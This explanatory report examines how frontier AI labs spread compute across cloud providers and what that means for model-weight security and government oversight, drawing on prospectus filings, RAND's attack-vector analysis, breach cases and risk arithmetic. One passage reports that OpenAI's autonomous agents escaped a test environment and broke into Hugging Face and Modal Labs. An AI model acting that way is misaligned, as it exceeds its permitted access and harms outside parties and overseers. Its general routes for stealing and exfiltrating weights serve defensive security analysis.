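# What happens to security and government oversight when AI labs use several cloud providers

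## How do AI labs use several cloud providers, and who controls what?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. This takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and many labs rent a large part of theirs from other firms. A compute provider is a firm that supplies computing power to AI developers. It is also a cloud provider if it rents that power to outside customers. The three largest cloud providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Multi-cloud means one customer using two or more cloud providers. Banks and retailers have done this for years, mostly for websites and databases, and frontier labs now do it for their AI models.

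Using several cloud providers raises two concerns. Each copy of a model at another company's site is one more to protect, and a government that wants to know what a lab is doing may have to ask several companies, each of which has seen only part of it.

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing (Form S-1) in October 2026. It was the first standalone frontier lab to do so; OpenAI has postponed its own listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the filing, as amended on 10 November, showed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing.

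### Weights, checkpoints and FLOP

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The training program gives the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Later stages change the weights further by rewarding the model for good answers or finished tasks. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without paying to train it. The file is small by data-centre standards. At two bytes per weight, a model with one trillion weights (an illustrative size, since labs rarely publish theirs) takes up two terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive.

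Hardware in a large cluster breaks often, so the cluster regularly saves checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights at that point and usually the other data needed to resume training. A checkpoint from late in a run may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the final model, so a lab has many files to protect.

Inference means using a trained model to produce answers. Engineers also call it serving when it is done for customers. The chips that run the model need its weights in their memory, so any site that serves a model must hold a complete working copy of it, even if the contracts don't mention one. The lab may divide that copy among dozens of chips, and the provider's staff may be unable to read it.

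A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Engineers measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and they can estimate the total *C* from either end. From the model's side,

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Roughly two of the six operations go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. From the hardware side,

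*C* ≈ *n* × *s* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* their peak speed, *u* the fraction of that speed they actually reach and *t* the running time in seconds. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% of peak for 90 days: the result is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The lab knows every quantity in both formulas. A provider knows *n* and *t* from its own records and *s* from the data sheet, but it must estimate *u* and guess whether the chips were used for training or serving. When a lab rents from several providers, the true total is the sum of one hardware term per provider, and no provider has the others' terms.

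### The layers of a rented cluster

In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider controls the building, the chips, the network and the control plane. The control plane is the management software that creates and configures customers' machines and can inspect or stop them. The lab controls what it runs on those machines.

Anthropic has begun to obtain the parts of this package separately. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that, under the plan, partners supply the property and power and run the sites day to day.

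| Layer | What belongs to it | Ordinary cloud rental | Anthropic Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Land, power, cooling, doors and guards | Provider | Site partner |
| Chips | Processors, servers, their built-in software | Provider | Anthropic leases them; site partner has physical access |
| Network | Links between chips and to the outside | Provider runs it; lab sets rules for its own part | Not disclosed |
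| Control plane | Creating, inspecting and stopping machines | Provider runs it; lab sends it requests | Not disclosed |
| Lab software | Training code, model code, staff permissions | Lab | Lab |
| Keys | The secrets that decrypt stored weights | Lab decides who may use them, often through the provider's key service | Not disclosed |

Labs do not publish exactly how they deploy a model on a rented site, but standard cloud practice is roughly as follows. The lab copies an encrypted weight file into the provider's storage, then requests machines from the control plane, which assigns them and starts them up. The machines identify themselves to a key service, which releases the decryption key. The lab's software decrypts the weights and loads them into the chips' memory, and the model starts to answer requests.

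At the start of that sequence, the provider holds a file it cannot read without the key. By the end, the readable numbers are in the memory of a machine in the provider's building, managed through the provider's control plane. Contracts, audits and internal rules limit what the provider's staff may do with that control, and special hardware can limit it further. A lab that rents controls its own accounts, but the provider controls the systems those accounts run on.

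Legal ownership is a poor guide to who controls the hardware. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed by the end of June that had not yet started. Lenders will own a good part of the hardware. In one $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, with deliveries expected from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. That company will own the machines, but financing them does not require it to have login access.

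A cloud provider can itself rent computing capacity from other companies. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from third parties was arriving late (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). A lab with a Microsoft contract may therefore be using machines in a building that a third party runs, and a count of the lab's contracts would miss that third party.

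### Three kinds of spreading

"Uses several clouds" can mean three quite different things.

A lab can train a model at one cloud provider and serve it from another. The lab has to copy the finished weights to the serving provider, so both companies host a complete copy, but the intermediate checkpoints can stay at the training site. The training provider can estimate the size of a training run from its long, steady load. The serving provider sees a load that varies with customer demand and learns little about how the model was trained.

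A lab can also divide its work by model, for example by keeping one model entirely at Amazon and another entirely at Google. A break-in at either provider then exposes only one model. Each provider can follow the model it hosts from training to use, but neither sees everything the lab is building. This separation is hard to maintain for a lab that sells through several clouds, because customers tend to want every model on the platform they already use.

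A lab can also split a single training run between providers. In the simplest method, each site keeps a full copy of the weights, processes its own share of the data, and exchanges corrections to the weights with the other sites before the next step. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, one set of corrections is about two terabytes. Sending it takes 16 seconds over a link of one terabit per second, and a run needs many thousands of steps. Researchers have developed methods that exchange less data or do so less often. Mixing chip types makes splitting a run harder, because each type needs its own low-level software and rounds numbers slightly differently. A cruder method needs no fast link. The lab trains for a month at one provider, then copies the latest checkpoint to another and continues there.

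Splitting a training run across providers complicates both security and government oversight. Each participating site holds the full weights at some point, as it would if it served the model, but no provider's records show the full size of the run. Splitting by job leaves one provider with a complete view of the training. Of the three arrangements, only splitting by model reduces the number of models an attacker can reach in a single break-in.

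The line between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Producing the attempts is inference, and a lab can do it at a site that never updates the model's weights. But the lab has to send updated weights to that site at intervals, so a provider whose machines seem to be only serving the model may be taking part in training.

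### How far it has gone

Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads" when the two companies signed their current contract in April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon's Rainier campus exists to train and run Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Explained*. It is less clear whether AWS is still the primary provider, because the amended filing commits Anthropic to spending at least $110.0 billion at Amazon over ten years and at least $121.3 billion at Google over a little more than seven. Sean calculates that this is $11.0 billion and $16.5 billion a year, respectively. Microsoft comes third, with a minimum of $44.9 billion. Anthropic's relationship with Google had already grown in October 2025, when Google agreed to supply up to one million of its own AI chips, called TPUs,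 according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025).

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the closest thing to a documented case of a lab giving different providers different jobs. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic said it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that month that the company was "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus", as quoted by Techopedia. The agreements have since grown from $1.25 billion a month to an expected $3.1 billion, and Anthropic expects the full capacity in December 2026, according to the S-1 passage in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Brown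 was describing inference, or running models for users, in the first weeks of the deal, so his remark doesn't show what the added chips are used for.

The often-quoted total for SpaceX, $120.5 billion, is a maximum, while the figures for Amazon, Google and Microsoft are minimums. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. The contracting company, SpaceX.AI (SpaceXAI in the filing, formerly xAI), makes the Grok models, so Anthropic's weights run on a direct competitor's machines.

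Anthropic has also signed contracts with smaller providers. The blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report of deals worth up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, and Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* mentions an agreement with CoreWeave from the spring of 2026. Anthropic has more signed contracts than places where its models run today, and much of what it has contracted for may never materialise. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money, and nearly all of that falls due after September 2027. For instance, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.

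OpenAI has spread its computing at least as widely, though its contracts are known mainly from announcements. Observer lists a five-year, $300 billion agreement with Oracle, as well as chip deals with AMD and Nvidia measured in gigawatts. In September 2025, CoreWeave put its contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion and said the latest was for training capacity. In October, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing. In November, OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with AWS for both training and serving models. Meta, which builds its own data centres, agreed in September 2025 to pay CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion. These figures date from when the deals were signed and may be out of date. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, for example, grew from about $45 billion to $120.5 billion between May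 and October 2026.

Google and SpaceX both supply computing power to other companies and need it themselves. SpaceX told investors it had enough capacity for its own training and inference as well as for its tenants, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Google, which designs its own chips and rents them to Anthropic, has agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, according to 龙玥's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*.

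| Developer | Provider | Agreement | Chips | Stated use | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | April 2026 | Trainium (Amazon's own) | Both (Mint) | Running |
| Anthropic | Google | October 2025; new contract March 2026 | TPUs | No breakdown | Running |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | November 2025 | GPUs | No breakdown | Minimum-spend period began November 2026 (Sean) |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | May to October 2026 | Nvidia | Serving, as of May 2026 (Techopedia) | Running; full capacity expected December 2026 |
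| Anthropic | Nscale, Lambda | Listed in the 2026 prospectus | Nvidia | No breakdown | Signed, partly conditional (Cape Fear Advisors) |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Direct, with Broadcom equipment | 2026 | TPUs | No breakdown | Deliveries from 2027 (UA.News) |
| OpenAI | Oracle | 2025 | No breakdown | No breakdown | Announced (Observer) |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | October 2025 (extension) | No breakdown | No breakdown | Long-standing supplier; extension announced |
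| OpenAI | AWS | November 2025 | Nvidia | Both | Announced, for immediate use |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | Nvidia | Training (latest contract) | Announced |
| Meta | CoreWeave | September 2025 | Nvidia | No breakdown | Announced |
| SpaceXAI | Its own data centres | n/a | Nvidia | Both (WIRED) | Running |
| Google | Its own data centres | n/a | TPUs | Both | Running |
| Google | SpaceX | 2026 | No breakdown | No breakdown | Signed (龙玥) |

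Anthropic's most prominent reason for using several cloud providers is a shortage of compute. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes its draft prospectus as calling demand "limited principally by the availability of compute". Before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic was rationing customers' access and its core services were up only about 99.1% of the time, according to Morningstar. Anthropic also cites lower costs and less dependence on any single supplier, according to UA.News, so its case is partly about resilience.

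### What is not public

These contracts don't establish which of the three kinds of spreading a lab practises overall. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, according to UA.News. That suggests jobs can move between providers as capacity allows, and that a label such as "serving" describes how a lab uses a provider at one moment. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. This breakdown, from the company's prospectus, doesn't show which provider did what. The agreements in the table neither document nor rule out a single training run split between companies.

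The contracts are mostly not public either. SpaceX argued to the US securities regulator in June that it need not file its agreements with Anthropic because of the 90-day exit, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX's later accounts attribute 34.5% of a quarter's revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which was identified as Anthropic only by a Bloomberg report citing an anonymous source. The terms on the provider's access to machines, logs or keys, which would be more useful to a security analyst than the prices, are also not public.

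The largest gap in public information concerns the model weights. No frontier lab publishes a list of the sites that store them, the number of copies, how checkpoints move between providers, or who holds the keys. Labs have decent security reasons for withholding this. Anthropic's prospectus warns that states and insiders could gain access to its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but such a warning does not reveal where the weights are stored. Sales channels do not reveal this either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their own customers, and together they brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, but a reseller can pass a customer's request on to machines somewhere else.

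We can infer a few of the places that have held model weights from what the companies have said. If Claude ran on Colossus to answer requests, a working copy of some Claude model was in memory in Memphis. If Amazon's sites both train and serve models, they have held finished weights and, at least for a time, training checkpoints.

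## How can model weights be stolen through a cloud provider?

To steal a model's weights, an attacker has to reach a readable copy and move it somewhere else. When a lab rents its machines, a cloud provider runs much of the equipment involved in both steps. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), contains the fullest public list of ways to steal weights. It describes 38 attack vectors in nine categories, where an attack vector is a method that gives an attacker access to the weights or brings them closer to it.

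### How RAND rated the attacks

Four of the nine categories cover familiar hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and keys, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. One covers attacks specific to AI software. The other four cover unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, for example), physical access, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which means bribing, blackmailing or planting people.

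RAND looked for a real case of each vector. Where it found none, it kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several said they knew of cases that were still secret. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 vectors.

RAND then rated how feasible each vector is for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). From least to most capable, the classes are hobbyists; professional hackers; criminal syndicates and insiders; leading state hacking groups in their standard operations; and the most capable states in their rare top-priority operations. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes. Eight of the vectors are probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states.

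The ratings come from expert judgement rather than measurement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Most interviewees commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on ratings they thought were wrong. It revised the ratings over several rounds and in workshops. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the final ratings a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion.

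A score estimates how likely one operation is to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences, not the overall chance of theft. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. A frontier lab renting from a large cloud provider should be better defended, but a state can try many times.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and what weaker attackers can do. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence operations and what states can do. Several routes through a cloud provider involve these disputed areas, so RAND's scores are least certain for some of the attacks that matter most here.

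### The routes through a provider

RAND sorts its attack vectors by method, so the ones involving a cloud provider are spread across the list. The table below regroups them. The last column is inferred from who runs each system in an ordinary cloud rental.

| Route | What the attacker gains | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff | Whatever the employee's job allows, in some cases emergency access to keys | Provider, from its internal records |
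| Control plane | The power to copy stored files, inspect machines or act as the customer | Provider; the lab only if the action appears in logs it receives |
| Failed separation between customers | A way from one customer's space into the shared machine | Provider |
| Stolen credentials | The permissions of a lab employee or program | Lab, from its account logs; provider, if the use looks unusual |
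| Physical access | Drives, running machines, or a place to attach a device | Whoever guards the building |
| Hardware supply | A foothold underneath the lab's software, in place before the lab arrives | Whoever inspects the equipment, with difficulty |

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Recruiting one is easier than it sounds, because the recruiter can pose as someone else and invent a cause that suits the employee's beliefs. Some employees would be especially useful to a recruiter because, experts told RAND, even well-defended systems may give a few people in operations, legal or law-enforcement roles "break glass" access for emergencies, which can include all the relevant encryption keys. Anthropic's prospectus warns that people might take jobs there under false identities, according to CBS News. Anthropic can screen its own applicants, but it depends on its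 cloud providers to screen theirs. RAND also lists cases where an organisation's own executives knowingly grant access, sometimes in secret and for payment.

Stolen credentials and attacks on the control plane, the provider's management software, can look alike from outside, since in both cases the attacker may appear to be a legitimate user. Credential theft is a failure of the lab's security, and the lab can cancel the stolen password or access key. Such thefts are common. RAND cites a Google Cloud finding that weak passwords accounted for nearly half of all security incidents on its customers' accounts. In a control-plane attack, the provider's security fails. An attacker who controls the management software can create new permissions, so the lab may have nothing to cancel. RAND's examples include ChaosDB, a set of attacks on Microsoft's Azure that allowed the remote takeover of customers'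 accounts.

A provider's failure to keep customers' data separate matters most when several customers share a machine. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one program read data that another had left in a graphics chip's memory. RAND notes that this data might include model weights. A frontier lab that rents whole machines, or a whole site as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, may not share its chips with other customers, which makes this route much less useful to a thief. The lab may still share the provider's storage, key-management and identity services with thousands of other customers.

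Physical attacks are rarer but do happen. RAND describes a robbery at a Chicago data facility, the fourth break-in there in two years, in which the attackers incapacitated a guard and took servers. Thieves would have little use for encrypted drives without the key. But a more patient intruder could attach a device that records the key when an authorised person next uses it, which is why RAND doesn't regard encryption alone as enough. A lab would not necessarily be safer keeping its weights in its own building, though. RAND counts cloud providers' data centres among the basic protections, and says organisations gain a variety of defences just by using a modern provider.

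Hardware can also arrive with security weaknesses. RAND cites flaws in the built-in software of equipment made by Gigabyte that put millions of data-centre servers at risk. It considers AI chips more vulnerable than older kinds of processor because the technology is less mature. In an ordinary rental, the provider chooses and inspects this equipment. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the chips, so it presumably does more of that work itself.

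A thief may be able to steal a less protected copy of the weights instead of the main one. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate attack vector, and its examples include leftover training checkpoints and temporary copies that a researcher forgot to delete. These files can sit in a provider's storage without anyone at the lab monitoring them. The provider can see that the files exist and how large they are, but it probably doesn't know that one of them is a nearly finished model.

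### Getting the weights out

Attackers who can read the weights still have to copy them out, and the file is large enough that defenders may notice the transfer. Sending the two-terabyte model from the previous section in one hour takes about 4.4 gigabits per second, which should stand out on a well-monitored network. Over 30 days, the transfer takes only about 6 megabits per second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream. A site that answers customers' requests sends data out all day, so a slow theft could be hard to spot there unless the lab or the provider strictly limits where the site's machines can send data.

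Research ideas are harder to protect in this respect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation can be enough to pass one on. This later report applies the same method to research ideas and finds 44 attack vectors.

According to RAND's report on weights, a thief who has a model's weights also needs enough computing power to run it and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture contains much less information than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from them.

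### The stolen Microsoft key

The best-documented failure of a large cloud provider began in May 2023, when hackers gained access to email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the hackers read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major security failures, linked the group to China.

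The hackers forged sign-in tokens, so they didn't need anyone's password. When a user signs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user to its other systems. The provider signs each token with a secret key, and its systems accept any token with a valid signature. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let it sign its own tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made the business email service accept it too. As a result, the group could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

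The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023, its security team noticed odd access to its mail, and the next day it received alerts from a rule it had written. The rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The department told Microsoft on 16 June, but Microsoft did not realise until 26 June that someone was forging tokens. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but by March 2024 it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

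The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

The group stole email, and the case doesn't show that the same key could have opened a lab's weight storage. But it does show that a state-linked group can get into customers' accounts through a weakness that only the provider can fix. Customers could not have kept the hackers out by changing their passwords. The case also complicates the table's last column, because Microsoft was best placed to notice the theft of its own key and still missed it. A customer that had not paid for the extra log would have had less chance of finding the intruders. The Board recommended that providers include a minimum standard of logging at no extra charge.

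### A flaw in software that many clouds share

In July 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz reported a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use NVIDIA's chips. A container runs a program in its own closed-off part of a machine. The flaw allowed a "container escape", in which a hostile program breaks out of its container and reaches the machine underneath. This could expose the data of any other customers using that machine.

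The Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, uses the case to show that a flaw in popular software affects customers whichever cloud they use. The weakness Wiz found is good evidence that the separation between customers can fail, but it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen weights that way.

Nobody outside the providers knows how common such flaws are. According to the Atlantic Council, providers do not disclose all the flaws that they can fix without customers having to act. In 2024, Microsoft and Google said they would publish identifiers for critical flaws in their cloud services, but each provider still decides which of its flaws are critical. There is also no systematic way to check whether a weakness in one provider's cloud exists in another's. The number of published flaws is therefore a minimum, and a provider with few of them may be secure or may disclose less.

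### Break-ins through suppliers in 2026

The closest recent case to a theft through a lab's cloud provider involves Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. It isn't a frontier lab, but it similarly depends on rented machines. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that on 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research and development machines. By the next day they had used the provider to reach those machines and run an unauthorised job on them. They gained access to internal data, invoices, datasets and what the company called other AI-related data. The published account does not mention model weights.

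Two Fireworks breaches that month also affected its customers, including Notion, a software company that used Fireworks to run openly available models. Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November and added on 6 November that the attackers might have accessed customer data. That was nearly two weeks after the break-in through the cloud provider. A lab whose provider rents capacity from a third company could face a similar delay, since the news may have to pass through several firms before it reaches the lab.

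Attackers can also get into a provider's machines through a mistake in a customer's program, even if the provider's own systems have no flaw and keep customers perfectly separated. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) confirmed that they also breached Modal Labs, a cloud platform for AI work. Modal's chief technology officer said that the agents had exploited a security gap in code that a customer was running on the platform, and that Modal's own systems had no flaw. Modal has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the problem it describes is common.

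In this case the attack came from a frontier lab. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to find out what its models had done in its own network and to Hugging Face and other third parties.

Criminals who break into cloud accounts often want to use AI models rather than steal their weights. Greig reports that Google's security teams have described "LLMjacking", in which hackers take over a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day. Because the hackers don't get a copy of the model, the victim can shut them out by cancelling the stolen credentials, whereas a lab has no way to recall stolen weights.

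### Has it happened to a frontier lab?

As of November 2026, no theft of a frontier lab's weights from a cloud provider appears to have been publicly confirmed. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Each company had already shared its model with selected outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in at a cloud provider.

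The lack of a confirmed case is reasonable evidence that attackers have rarely or never stolen weights to publish them or to demand money for keeping them private. Either aim would eventually require them to make the theft known. The lack of a case is weaker evidence about states, because a state that wanted to study a rival's model or use it quietly would have strong reason to stay silent. The lab might not notice the theft either, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

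The absence of public reports is weaker evidence against a theft if such thefts rarely become public. Suppose someone starts with a 20% estimate that a state has stolen frontier weights through a cloud provider. If such a theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 2%. If the chance were 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

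Evidence about state hacking suggests that the second case is closer to the truth. RAND reports that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a breach may not have to tell the public. The US government also has fewer ways to find out what went wrong than it did in 2023, because it dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board in early 2025, according to the Atlantic Council.

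## Does each added provider make theft more likely?

A thief needs only one readable copy of a model's weights and can target whichever is easiest to steal, so a lab that keeps copies with three providers has to protect all of them. This suggests each added provider makes theft more likely. There is no confirmed theft to test this against, so the available evidence is a simple probability calculation, official security advice and some studies of ordinary companies.

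### The basic calculation

Let *p*₁ be the probability that someone steals the weights through the first provider in a given year, *p*₂ the probability for the second, and so on up to *p*ₙ. Suppose these risks are independent, so that a theft through one provider makes a theft through another neither more nor less likely. Then

*P*(theft) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)...(1 − *p*ₙ)

No term in brackets can exceed 1, so on these assumptions adding a provider never lowers the total.

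The percentages in the examples below are illustrative, since the real ones are unknown. Suppose a lab uses one provider, and the chance of its weights being stolen there is 1% a year. If the lab adds a second provider with a 1% chance and a third with a 3% chance, the total chance rises to 4.9%. The 3% provider accounts for about three quarters of the increase.

A thief can also get the weights through the lab itself. RAND describes a breach at LastPass, a password-manager company, in which attackers recorded what an employee typed on a personal computer and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. Suppose routes like this, which don't depend on the provider, add a yearly risk of 5%.

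| Providers | Risk through providers | Total with the 5% risk added |
|---|---|---|
| One at 1% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Two at 1% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Two at 1%, one at 3% | 4.9% | 9.7% |

With the 5% risk included, going from one provider to three multiplies the lab's total risk by about 1.6 instead of about five. Critics of multi-cloud could quote the larger figure and defenders the smaller for the same lab. The increase in percentage points is the better guide to a decision, and it hardly changes (3.9 without the 5% risk, 3.7 with it). With these numbers, dropping the 3% provider would lower the lab's total risk by 2.8 points, and halving the 5% risk would lower it by 2.4.

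### Providers that don't hold the weights

The formula should include only providers through which a thief could reach a copy. A provider that hosts the lab's website or runs experiments on small models may add almost nothing to the risk of theft.

Splitting models between providers also changes the risk. Suppose a lab has two models and two providers, and each provider has a 1% chance of a break-in that exposes everything it holds. If both models are at both providers, each model has a 2.0% chance of being stolen. If each provider holds one model, that falls to 1%, the same as if both models were at one provider. With one model at each provider, the lab is about twice as likely to lose at least one model as it would be with a single provider, but much less likely to lose both.

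An attacker can use a provider that doesn't hold the weights to get into one that does. *Multi-Cloud Architecture Challenges* (Iorga, Goren and colleagues, 2026), a draft report from the US standards agency NIST, describes how an attack might combine weaknesses in three services: a publicly reachable interface in one, a badly set access policy in another, and a known flaw in a third. Each weakness might look harmless to the team responsible for it. The report also notes that weak controls on powerful accounts make it easier for an attacker who takes over one account to move between providers. Guidance from the US National Security Agency, *Account for Complexities Introduced by Hybrid Cloud and Multi-Cloud Environments* (2024), says a badly configured network can lead to breaches in several clouds at once. A lab can therefore leave a provider out of the formula only if no machine or account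 there can reach the weights elsewhere.

### Copies and sites

RAND's most relevant advice is to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with monitoring and access control. It calls this critical at SL2 because many other protections depend on it. RAND also says a lab should either block copies that break its rules or regularly search its network for them. It cites Uber as one example of neglected copies, because the company kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment where attackers found them.

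This advice is about systems, and RAND doesn't say that a lab should use only one company. A lab with three providers could follow it by keeping one closely watched store at each and deleting everything else. That lab might well be safer than a lab with one provider that ignores the advice and lets researchers scatter checkpoints across hundreds of storage folders.

Using several providers makes the advice harder to follow, though, because the lab has to track working copies and other files in several storage systems. In Iorga and colleagues' ranking of improvements that would make other security problems easier to solve, a complete inventory of what an organisation has in all its clouds comes first. They also point out that cloud services for storing passwords and keys usually work best inside one provider, so organisations tend to end up with copies of the same ones in several places. For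 a lab, those copies could include the keys that decrypt the weights.

The number of buildings matters as well. Some risks come with each company, such as an attack on its control plane, and others come with each site, such as a break-in by a guard. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.5% per provider and 0.1% per site, with a copy of the weights at every site:

| Arrangement | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| One provider, 12 sites | 1.7% |
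| Three providers, 12 sites in total | 2.7% |
| One provider, 36 sites | 4.0% |

The lab with one provider and 36 sites has the highest risk of the three. Labs add providers largely to get more computing power, and a single company supplying the same amount would need many sites too, so the fair comparison is between the first two rows. Comparing a small lab on one cloud with a large lab on three would make the extra providers seem to cause risks that come from growth.

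### Weaknesses that providers share

Providers' risks aren't fully independent, as the flaw in Nvidia's container software showed. The Atlantic Council cites research showing that separately built cloud services can have similar flaws because they rely on the same open-source code. It also mentions a hacking competition run by Wiz, where participants found more than 11 vulnerabilities in open-source software underlying cloud infrastructure. RAND gives the older example of OpenSSL, which many servers use to encrypt internet traffic. Researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in it over nine years.

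In this calculation, each added provider raises the risk of theft less when the providers share weaknesses, because an attacker whose method works on all of them could already have used it on the first. If three providers each carry a 1% risk, the total is 3.0% when their risks are independent, 2.0% when half of each provider's risk comes from a single flaw they all share, and 1% when all of it does.

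This can only help so much. However the risks are related, the total risk can't be lower than the risk at the most vulnerable provider or higher than the sum of the risks. For providers at 1%, 1% and 3%, the total must be between 3% and 5%. So adding the 3% provider at least triples the original 1% risk, even if every successful attack relies on a weakness that several providers share.

An added provider can also make theft more likely by being slower to fix a flaw that both providers have. If one provider fixes the flaw in two days and the other takes three weeks, a lab with weights at both is exposed for three weeks.

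### Is the second provider safer than the first?

A lab might reasonably want a second provider because it has better security. Suppose the risk of theft is 3% at the first provider and 1% at the second. Moving all the weights to the second would cut the risk to 1%, but keeping copies at both would raise it to 4.0%. The lab benefits only if it removes the copies from the weaker provider, or at least doesn't store its most valuable models there.

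It is hard to tell from public data which providers are safer. The security company CyCognito found easily exploitable vulnerabilities on 2% of the customer systems it examined at AWS and Azure, 5% at Google Cloud and more than 13% at other clouds, according to Security Today's *1 in 3 Easily Exploitable Vulnerabilities Found on Cloud Assets* (2025). Critical vulnerabilities were rare everywhere but about ten times as common on the other clouds.

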